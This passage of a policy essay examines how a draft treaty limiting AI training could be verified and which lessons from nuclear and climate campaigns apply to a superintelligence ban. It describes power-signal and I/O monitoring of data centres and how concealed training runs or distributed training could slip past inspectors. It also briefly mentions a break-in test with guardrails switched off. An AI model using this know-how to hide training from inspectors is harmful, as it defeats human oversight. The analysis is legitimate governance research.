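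The study also covers a much easier problem than the one the draft treaty poses, because it deals with thousands of chips running for months. Five thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent of top speed would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, sixteen times the treaty's upper limit. A method that reliably caught such a run might miss a smaller one that still broke the treaty.

Researchers have most recently tested power use as a signal. In large training runs, thousands of chips typically calculate in step and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. Answering users' questions produces a more irregular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that a meter outside the chips can detect this kind of training even when the operator has declared only ordinary use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026)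 examines the current entering a single Nvidia H200 and includes recordings of training concealed within declared work. Results from one model of chip may not hold for the many kinds in use around the world.

False alarms could be as much of a problem as missed violations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software using data on power, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Power data alone could not distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. As of April 2026, no published study had measured how often a power-based method raises a false alarm.

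A test's error rate matters much more when violations are rare. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 data centers, one of which is hiding a forbidden run, and their test is right 95 percent of the time, both for centers that break the rules and for those that don't. The test will probably catch the violator, but it will also wrongly flag about 50 other centers. Inspectors stationed at a declared site could soon clear up a mistake, but for suspected secret sites, the draft treaty allows only 20 special inspections a year in any one country, and the United States and China must both agree to each one.

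Another approach is to make forbidden work physically difficult. Chips training a large model exchange far more data than chips answering questions, so connecting them with slow cables would hamper training but still let them answer questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this promising because existing equipment could probably do it. But the method depends on how developers train models today. As they get better at training across separate sites, slow cables may hamper them less, and inspectors may also have to check data centers with only a few hundred chips, which would add greatly to the work.

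Secrecy is another obstacle, because companies will not want foreign inspectors near their models, and armies will want them even less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record everything entering and leaving a group of chips, so that inspectors could later check whether the declared work accounts for the recorded data. Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. So far the device is only a design, and nobody has shown that it works in a large data center.

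Scher and colleagues do not assume any of this will be ready. Their draft starts with on-site inspectors and requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify. They cite a 2024 estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and a year later they knew of no significant progress. If governments adopted the treaty before the technology matured, people could therefore lose some of the AI services they already use, even though the treaty is meant to preserve them.

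Inspectors would also have more to check as models improve. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought looking for training was enough, because existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much just by running. If Amodei is right that AI has since begun to speed up the development of its successors, inspectors would also have to know what finished models were being used for. AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are not sure how much those scans miss.

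## Which campaign lessons carry over

Inspection methods are no use until governments want to adopt them, and a campaign's job is to persuade them to. People in the AI debate often draw on seven lessons from the nuclear and climate movements. AI campaigners can rely on each lesson only if their own case meets the condition it depends on.

### A simple demand that binds both rivals

The sociologist David Meyer observes in *How to Save the World* that antinuclear movements have formed around demands short enough to fit on a placard. The nuclear freeze is the best example. A voter could support it without knowing anything about missiles, and because it applied to both superpowers, supporters had an answer when critics accused them of wanting to disarm alone.

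Reagan's staff took the freeze movement seriously, as shown by White House memos from the spring of 1982 that the historian Henry Maar quotes in *A Force to be Reckoned With*. William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" the administration faced. Another aide, Red Cavaney, thought it would be "exceedingly difficult" to neutralize the movement completely and advised against mocking its supporters. By late May the White House had a special group working against the freeze. James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, argued that the administration could win over part of the movement only by adopting its language.

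Members of Reagan's administration had talked about prevailing in a nuclear war, but from April 1982 Reagan said that nobody could win one. In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. It promised safety from nuclear weapons without a freeze, and Maar thinks it took away the movement's momentum. Members of Congress also found a way to agree with the campaign without committing to much. That May, the House passed a nonbinding resolution that left the superpowers to decide when and how to stop. The same month, Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads.

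The memos prove that officials were worried, but they are weaker evidence that the freeze campaign changed policy, because most of them are plans for better publicity.

Historians disagree most about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Laura Reed (2024), in *Seismic Impact*, gives freeze activists part of the credit. Meyer thinks the movement pushed Reagan back to arms control, which gave Gorbachev room to pursue reform. J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson both doubt the movement's influence in their books, and Paul Lettow credits Reagan's own wish to abolish nuclear weapons.

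Judging by the dates, the freeze campaign seems to have played a modest part. Reagan first offered to give up intermediate-range missiles in November 1981. That was before the freeze became a national campaign, but a month after hundreds of thousands of West Europeans had marched against new American missiles. Most observers thought he expected Moscow to refuse, and it did. NATO began deploying the missiles in 1983, which a freeze would have prevented. Four years later Gorbachev accepted much the same offer. Protesters may have helped prompt the offer, but they were mostly European, and it produced no agreement until the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted one.

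Meyer also notes that movements often succeed by pushing policy back to where it was. The United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated arms limits throughout the 1970s, so an official who wanted to calm the public in 1982 could send experienced negotiators back to Geneva. AI campaigners have no earlier policy of restraint to restore, so a government that gave in to them would have to invent one.

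Fixed demands also go out of date faster in AI. In September 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that movements unite around a vague idea and a specific demand, and judge their success by the demand. If leaders change it, supporters feel betrayed and start fighting among themselves. But AI safety policy has to keep changing, because the right policy depends on things such as how good Chinese models are and how much of a model's ability comes from its initial training. Leicht thought two demands were already unworkable, a pause at GPT-4's level and a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A year later Sanders and Casar chose the 10²⁵ threshold for their pause.

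Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their supporters, because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Leicht points out that nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. A campaign to ban advanced AI therefore has no agreed measure to show its supporters when it wants to change course.

His argument works well against numerical limits but less well against the ban itself. The demand "Neither country builds superintelligence" would not go out of date until somebody built one. Forsberg also asked for a halt in plain terms and left the details to negotiators. The lesson carries over in a modified form, with campaigners keeping the demand fixed and letting officials revise the numbers, as the Sanders-Casar bill would. They should also name both countries in the demand, as the MIRI draft treaty does.

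### Instruments before the treaty

On August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Gorbachev stopped Soviet underground nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan refused. American opponents of a test ban had long claimed that the Soviet Union could cheat by exploding bombs in huge caverns, which they said would make the tremors 300 times weaker. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three physicists who took part, describes how scientists set out to show that monitoring could work.

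An international group of legislators asked Charles Archambeau, an American expert on detecting nuclear tests, to design a monitoring system, and he proposed clusters of seismic stations around the test sites. That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov suggested that scientists run such a project themselves with private money. Frank von Hippel, then chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, promised to look for Western backers. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had been working on a similar plan. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, he proposed joint stations around the test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada. Velikhov sought his government's approval over a weekend, then signed.

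The team chose seismometers that recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used, because explosions are easier to tell from earthquakes at those frequencies. In a Norwegian station's recordings from September 1979, waves from a distant earthquake dominated the trace between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but a half-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan stood out as a narrow spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz.

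American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on July 9, 1986, about two months after the workshop. They and their Soviet colleagues set up three stations around the test site and put the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 meters deep, away from surface noise. Soviet seismologists went to Nevada two years later. The teams also used chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the rock carried tremors.

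In August 1986 the House voted to halt American nuclear tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. A congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop worked on the measure. The Senate agreed six years later, and President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium in October 1992. In 1996 negotiators finished a treaty banning all nuclear tests. It can't take effect until nine more countries, including the United States, ratify it, but North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

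Von Hippel and his co-authors naturally stress what scientists did, but the end of the Cold War probably changed more Senate votes than the seismometers did. They also describe methods that worked but governments have not used. One uses traces in a reactor's graphite to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has produced. A national laboratory confirmed its accuracy, but no arms agreement includes it.

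When a verification method is not ready, a treaty may end up covering less. The 1987 missile treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy missiles but let them keep the warheads. A Reagan official explained that verifying the destruction of warheads would be too intrusive.

AI researchers could run a similar experiment. A Chinese and an American university could each set up a small cluster of chips, let the other install meters, and take turns trying to hide a training run. This would produce a false-alarm rate, which studies of power monitoring still lacked in the spring of 2026. Some conditions are worse than in 1986. Gorbachev wanted to show that his country had nothing to hide, whereas neither government is now asking foreigners to inspect its AI. The seismometers also stood well outside the secret site, while some AI monitors have to sit beside the chips. But a university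 experiment needs no treaty, and its results would help to enforce a ban, a pause or a cap. This lesson carries over, and campaigners need less political support to act on it than on any of the others.

### Do radicals help moderates?

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the radical flank effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate. Participants who read about a radical group as well as a moderate one supported the moderates more than participants who did not. The radicals made the moderates look reasonable by comparison. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but a radical agenda alone did not.

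Protests by Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposes new oil and gas projects, allowed a test outside the laboratory. In November 2022 its members spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed the same sample of about 1,400 Britons before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, an increase that would equal about 1.75 million people across the country. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth.

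The effect is small, and the researchers had no comparison group that the protests had not reached, so other news may explain part of it. There were also signs of polarization. Among people who felt little connection to the moderate group beforehand, those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become less supportive of climate policy.

Disruptive tactics usually make the activists who use them less popular. In a 2020 study, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people identified less with a movement the more extreme its protest was. Average identification scores fell from 2.70 for a moderate protest to 2.28 for the most extreme. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers two newer studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded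 a property and spray-painted it. The extreme tactics turned people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that these tactics reduced support for climate action. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) found that people's judgments of climate activism were associated with both the activists' tactics and the framing of news reports. Those judgments were in turn associated with people's willingness to pay a cost for climate action.

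No published experiment seems to have tested the radical flank effect with AI groups. The closest is a small pilot by Noah Wilson, which tested the effect of a message rather than a radical group. Participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, 79 percent said they were more concerned, and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures probably exaggerate any lasting effect, because participants were reporting their own change of mind just after reading one side's case.

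The result about tactics is awkward for AI campaigners, because most of them make a radical demand but use legal methods. PauseAI, for example, forbids its members to break the law. If Simpson and colleagues are right, calling for a ban may not by itself make a licensing bill look moderate. An inexpensive survey could test this by telling half of the respondents about the Sanders-Casar ban before asking all of them about licensing.

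Campaigners would be wrong to conclude that they need rougher tactics, because real violence has consequences that a survey about fictional activists does not measure. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 over an alleged threat by a member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence, but an attack would have discredited much less confrontational organizations as well.

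Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly distinct. He doubts the public would do so in AI safety, where the same donors may support both and few outsiders can tell the groups apart. The lesson therefore carries over only if moderate groups have visibly separate funding, staff and leaders. The demand for a ban can't be expected to help them by itself.

### Blaming an industry that agrees

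Campaigners who can't yet change the law often try to make an industry disreputable. In 2013 three Oxford researchers, Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury, reviewed campaigns urging investors to sell shares, including campaigns against tobacco companies and apartheid South Africa. They concluded that the sales did little direct damage. Stigma did more, because it could put off customers, recruits and politicians, and almost every campaign they studied had led to restrictive laws. Those campaigns also had other advantages, so the laws don't prove that stigma works.

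Felix De Simone, an organizer at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, wants AI campaigners to learn from the case against Exxon. He told Transformer that some people in AI safety still divide AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" although they are all in the same race.

That case rested on concealment, whereas AI executives admit the danger. Campaigners can still call them reckless, and some people will find recklessness worse than lying. But investors and legislators learn nothing new from the accusation.

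Condemning every company equally could also backfire. If campaigners use a company's warnings against it, its lawyers will advise it to stop giving them. The engineers who worry most about safety are probably the most likely to feel ashamed and leave. Anthropic, which paid for much of the midterm campaign for stricter rules, would have less reason to fund another.

This lesson does not carry over in the form climate campaigners used. Nuclear disarmament groups may offer a better model, because they directed the stigma at the weapon. Reed explains that they presented nuclear weapons as a humanitarian problem instead of a national security issue, which helped them win the 2017 prohibition treaty. If campaigners directed the stigma at superintelligence, AI company employees could agree, without having to see themselves as villains, that nobody should build it. However, no nuclear-armed state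 has changed its policy because of the 2017 treaty.

### When a crisis comes

Many climate campaigners have hoped that a big enough disaster would force governments to act. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites disasters that did not, including Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022. The essay follows the philosopher Roman Krznaric, who argues that rapid change takes a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas that are ready to use, at the same time.

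Germany's exit from nuclear power fits his account. The German Green Party grew out of the antinuclear protests of the 1970s, and a government that included the party had planned a phase-out. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the life of the country's reactors. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, protests broke out across Germany and the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections. She reversed her policy within months, and the last reactors closed in April 2023. People in Britain and France saw the same accident on television, but the antinuclear movements there were weaker, and both countries kept nuclear power.

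Krznaric's theory is hard to disprove, since any movement that wins looks strong enough in hindsight. But Meyer reaches a similar conclusion from a longer record. He found that antinuclear movements grew when experts disagreed in public or a government changed course. Organizers could not control these events, but they could keep going through years when hardly anyone paid attention. Forsberg's proposal was already circulating when Reagan took office, so people who became alarmed by his administration had something to join.

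The Hugging Face break-in showed how a crisis plays out when there isn't much of a movement. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes a familiar sequence in which people were shocked, then heard the reply that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the guardrails for the test, and then moved on to other news. This account is a little too gloomy, since OpenAI temporarily paused some of its training, and Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. But these responses came from a company and politicians, and Congress has not passed a law.

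Organized support for a ban was small in 2026. PauseAI says it has operated on about $600,000 in total since it began in 2023, less than 1 percent of what Anthropic's allies spent on the midterms. At one count in 2026, a little over 1,000 people had pledged to join a march on Washington against superintelligence, compared with the million who rallied for nuclear disarmament in New York in 1982.

The lesson holds for AI, but a first AI crisis could be one nobody recovers from. Campaigners can prepare for a smaller crisis by drafting a bill and getting local chapters running beforehand.

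### Should there be a mass movement?

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to build a movement in case a crisis needs one. Most of them have worked as researchers at AI companies or as advisers to governments. Transformer lists their successes, including President Biden's executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. It also notes that these were fragile, since Trump revoked the order and the EU has delayed some of its rules.

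Supporters of a mass movement argue that politicians need voters to back them up and that moderation has achieved little. They point to California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety plans and audits for the largest models. It was far milder than a ban, but most of the industry fought it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The example is weaker evidence than they think, because a year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which advocates had won without mass protests.

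Leicht mainly fears that a movement's founders would be unable to control its direction. He says the argument about losing control of AI is too complicated to attract a crowd, so organizers would recruit people through concerns about jobs and the environment and dislike of technology companies, and those causes would come to dominate the movement. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that such an alliance would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstood the problem. He gave the dispute over data centers' water use as an example.

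Leicht also thinks a manufactured movement would spoil support that already exists. In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI, and 99 senators voted to strike the proposal. He believes the opposition, which Steve Bannon helped lead, succeeded because it looked genuine. If AI safety donors had paid to organize it, the other side could have dismissed every phone call as staged. He prefers narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as Encode, a youth organization that has had some success with legislation against sexual images of children.

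Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Just Stop Oil study and wrote a report on AI activism for the research group Social Change Lab, told Transformer that experts underestimate what the public can understand. She says climate groups disagree about nearly everything but all want to limit warming. She is unsure whether screenwriters, opponents of data centers and people who fear extinction could ever agree on a goal like that. De Simone thinks a broad movement can work if members accept the group's proposed solution, whatever their reasons, and if the movement does not become one party's cause. Staying nonpartisan will be harder now that the best-known ban bill comes from Sanders and a Democrat.

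Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with popular support against an entrenched industry. But the law that ended the slave trade came 20 years after the campaign's founding committee formed in 1787, and ending slavery itself took about three decades more.

The table gives rough estimates of how much protests changed past decisions about technology. They are one person's guesses, based on two to five hours of research per case. A figure of 30 means that protests made the decision 30 percentage points more likely.

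| Decision | Estimated effect of protests, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain's additional emissions cuts in 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on dimming sunlight, in Sweden | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's halt to approving new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30 to 50 |
| Reagan's shift toward the freeze movement's position, 1980s | 20 to 40 |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power | 10 to 30 |
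| Nuclear arms treaties that followed Reagan's shift | 5 to 15 |
| Stricter international rules on ozone-destroying gases from 1990 | 1 to 10 |

The estimates probably lean too high. The person who made them had taken part in AI protests and looked for cases in which protest might have mattered, which leaves out many campaigns that achieved nothing. The first version also treated each decision as certain once people had protested, and the author revised the text after a reader pointed this out. Still, the pattern is plausible. Protesters seem to have had more influence over single projects and national policies than over treaties, where other governments also have to agree, and a lasting ban on superintelligence would need a treaty.

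The campaign against data centers bears out Leicht's fear of capture. But it grew before AI safety groups had decided whether they wanted a movement. Their main choice now is whether to send organizers into it. Staying out would better protect their reputation but leave others to decide the campaign's demands.

### Adaptation as surrender

Climate campaigners long avoided talking about adaptation, such as sea walls and drought-resistant crops, because it sounded like giving up on cutting emissions. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes Al Gore, who wrote in 1992 that believing people could adapt to almost anything was "a kind of laziness." He had changed his mind by 2008, but the neglect was expensive. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that developing countries would need at least $310 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, about 12 times what they received from foreign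 governments and development banks in 2023.

The essay warns AI campaigners against the same mistake. It cites researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British institute, who argue that controlling who builds advanced AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They say societies should therefore also reduce the harm AI does once it exists, for example by repairing insecure software before AI finds the flaws or by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

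The nuclear movement learned the opposite lesson in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration planned to evacuate cities before a nuclear attack. T. K. Jones, a Pentagon official, told the journalist Robert Scheer that people could survive by digging holes and covering them with doors and dirt, and that everybody would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around." Physicians replied that no medical system could cope with a nuclear war, and that pretending otherwise made war more likely. Many local governments refused to take part in the evacuation plans.

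Adaptation makes sense for harms that people will survive and can prepare for, which include most of the harms expected from AI. Better defenses against hacking or engineered viruses would be worth having whether AI is banned, paused or left unrestricted. They would matter most if people could evade a ban or pause by running capable models on hardware that inspectors never see.

If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, it is closer to the nuclear case. A government that claimed good network security could keep a superintelligence under control would be like one that told people they could survive a nuclear war by digging shelters. The lesson still applies, with a change. Campaigners should support defenses against the AI systems that exist or soon will, but object when anyone presents those defenses as a reason to build superintelligence.

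### China's change of course

China helped wreck the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, but it now installs more renewable power than the rest of the world combined. *Notes from the other existential risk* concludes that climate campaigners were mostly wrong to see China as a permanent obstacle, although it is still by far the largest emitter and outside analysts rate its climate plans as highly insufficient. The essay suggests that American AI companies may find talk of a race with China convenient because it helps them avoid strict rules.

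China has changed its position on nuclear weapons too. It denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory for more than two decades, then joined in 1992. It held its last nuclear test in July 1996 and signed the test ban treaty that September.

China acted on climate and nuclear testing when doing so suited it. Clean energy gave it a huge export industry and less smog, and it gave up nuclear testing only after finishing a last series of tests. A halt to advanced AI would bring China no comparable reward, especially while it was behind the United States.

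There are a few signs of interest. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites China's part in international talks, the concern for safety in its revised AI framework, and its support for models that anyone can download. But such models would make a ban harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model after people have copied it.

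The lesson about China carries over as a reason to keep asking for its cooperation. Campaigners can easily invite Chinese scientists to a workshop or write a demand that covers both countries, and assuming that China will refuse makes its refusal more likely. But China's record on climate doesn't show that it would give up a technology it wants, and any agreement would have to include inspections.

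| Lesson | What it depends on | Does AI meet the condition? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a simple demand that binds both rivals | A demand that stays relevant for years | The ban does, but numerical limits don't | Holds if altered |
| Build verification early | Scientists on both sides who can work together | Partly, since neither government is inviting inspection | Holds |
| Radicals help moderates | Radical tactics, and moderates the public can tell apart | Mostly not, and nobody has tested it | Holds if altered |
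| Stigmatize the industry | A danger the industry hides or denies | No | Fails |
| Have a movement ready for a crisis | Organizers who last until one comes | Barely | Holds |
| Don't treat adaptation as surrender | Harm that people can survive | Yes for most harms, perhaps not for superintelligence | Holds if altered |
| Don't write off the rival state | A reason for the rival to change its mind | Unclear | Holds |
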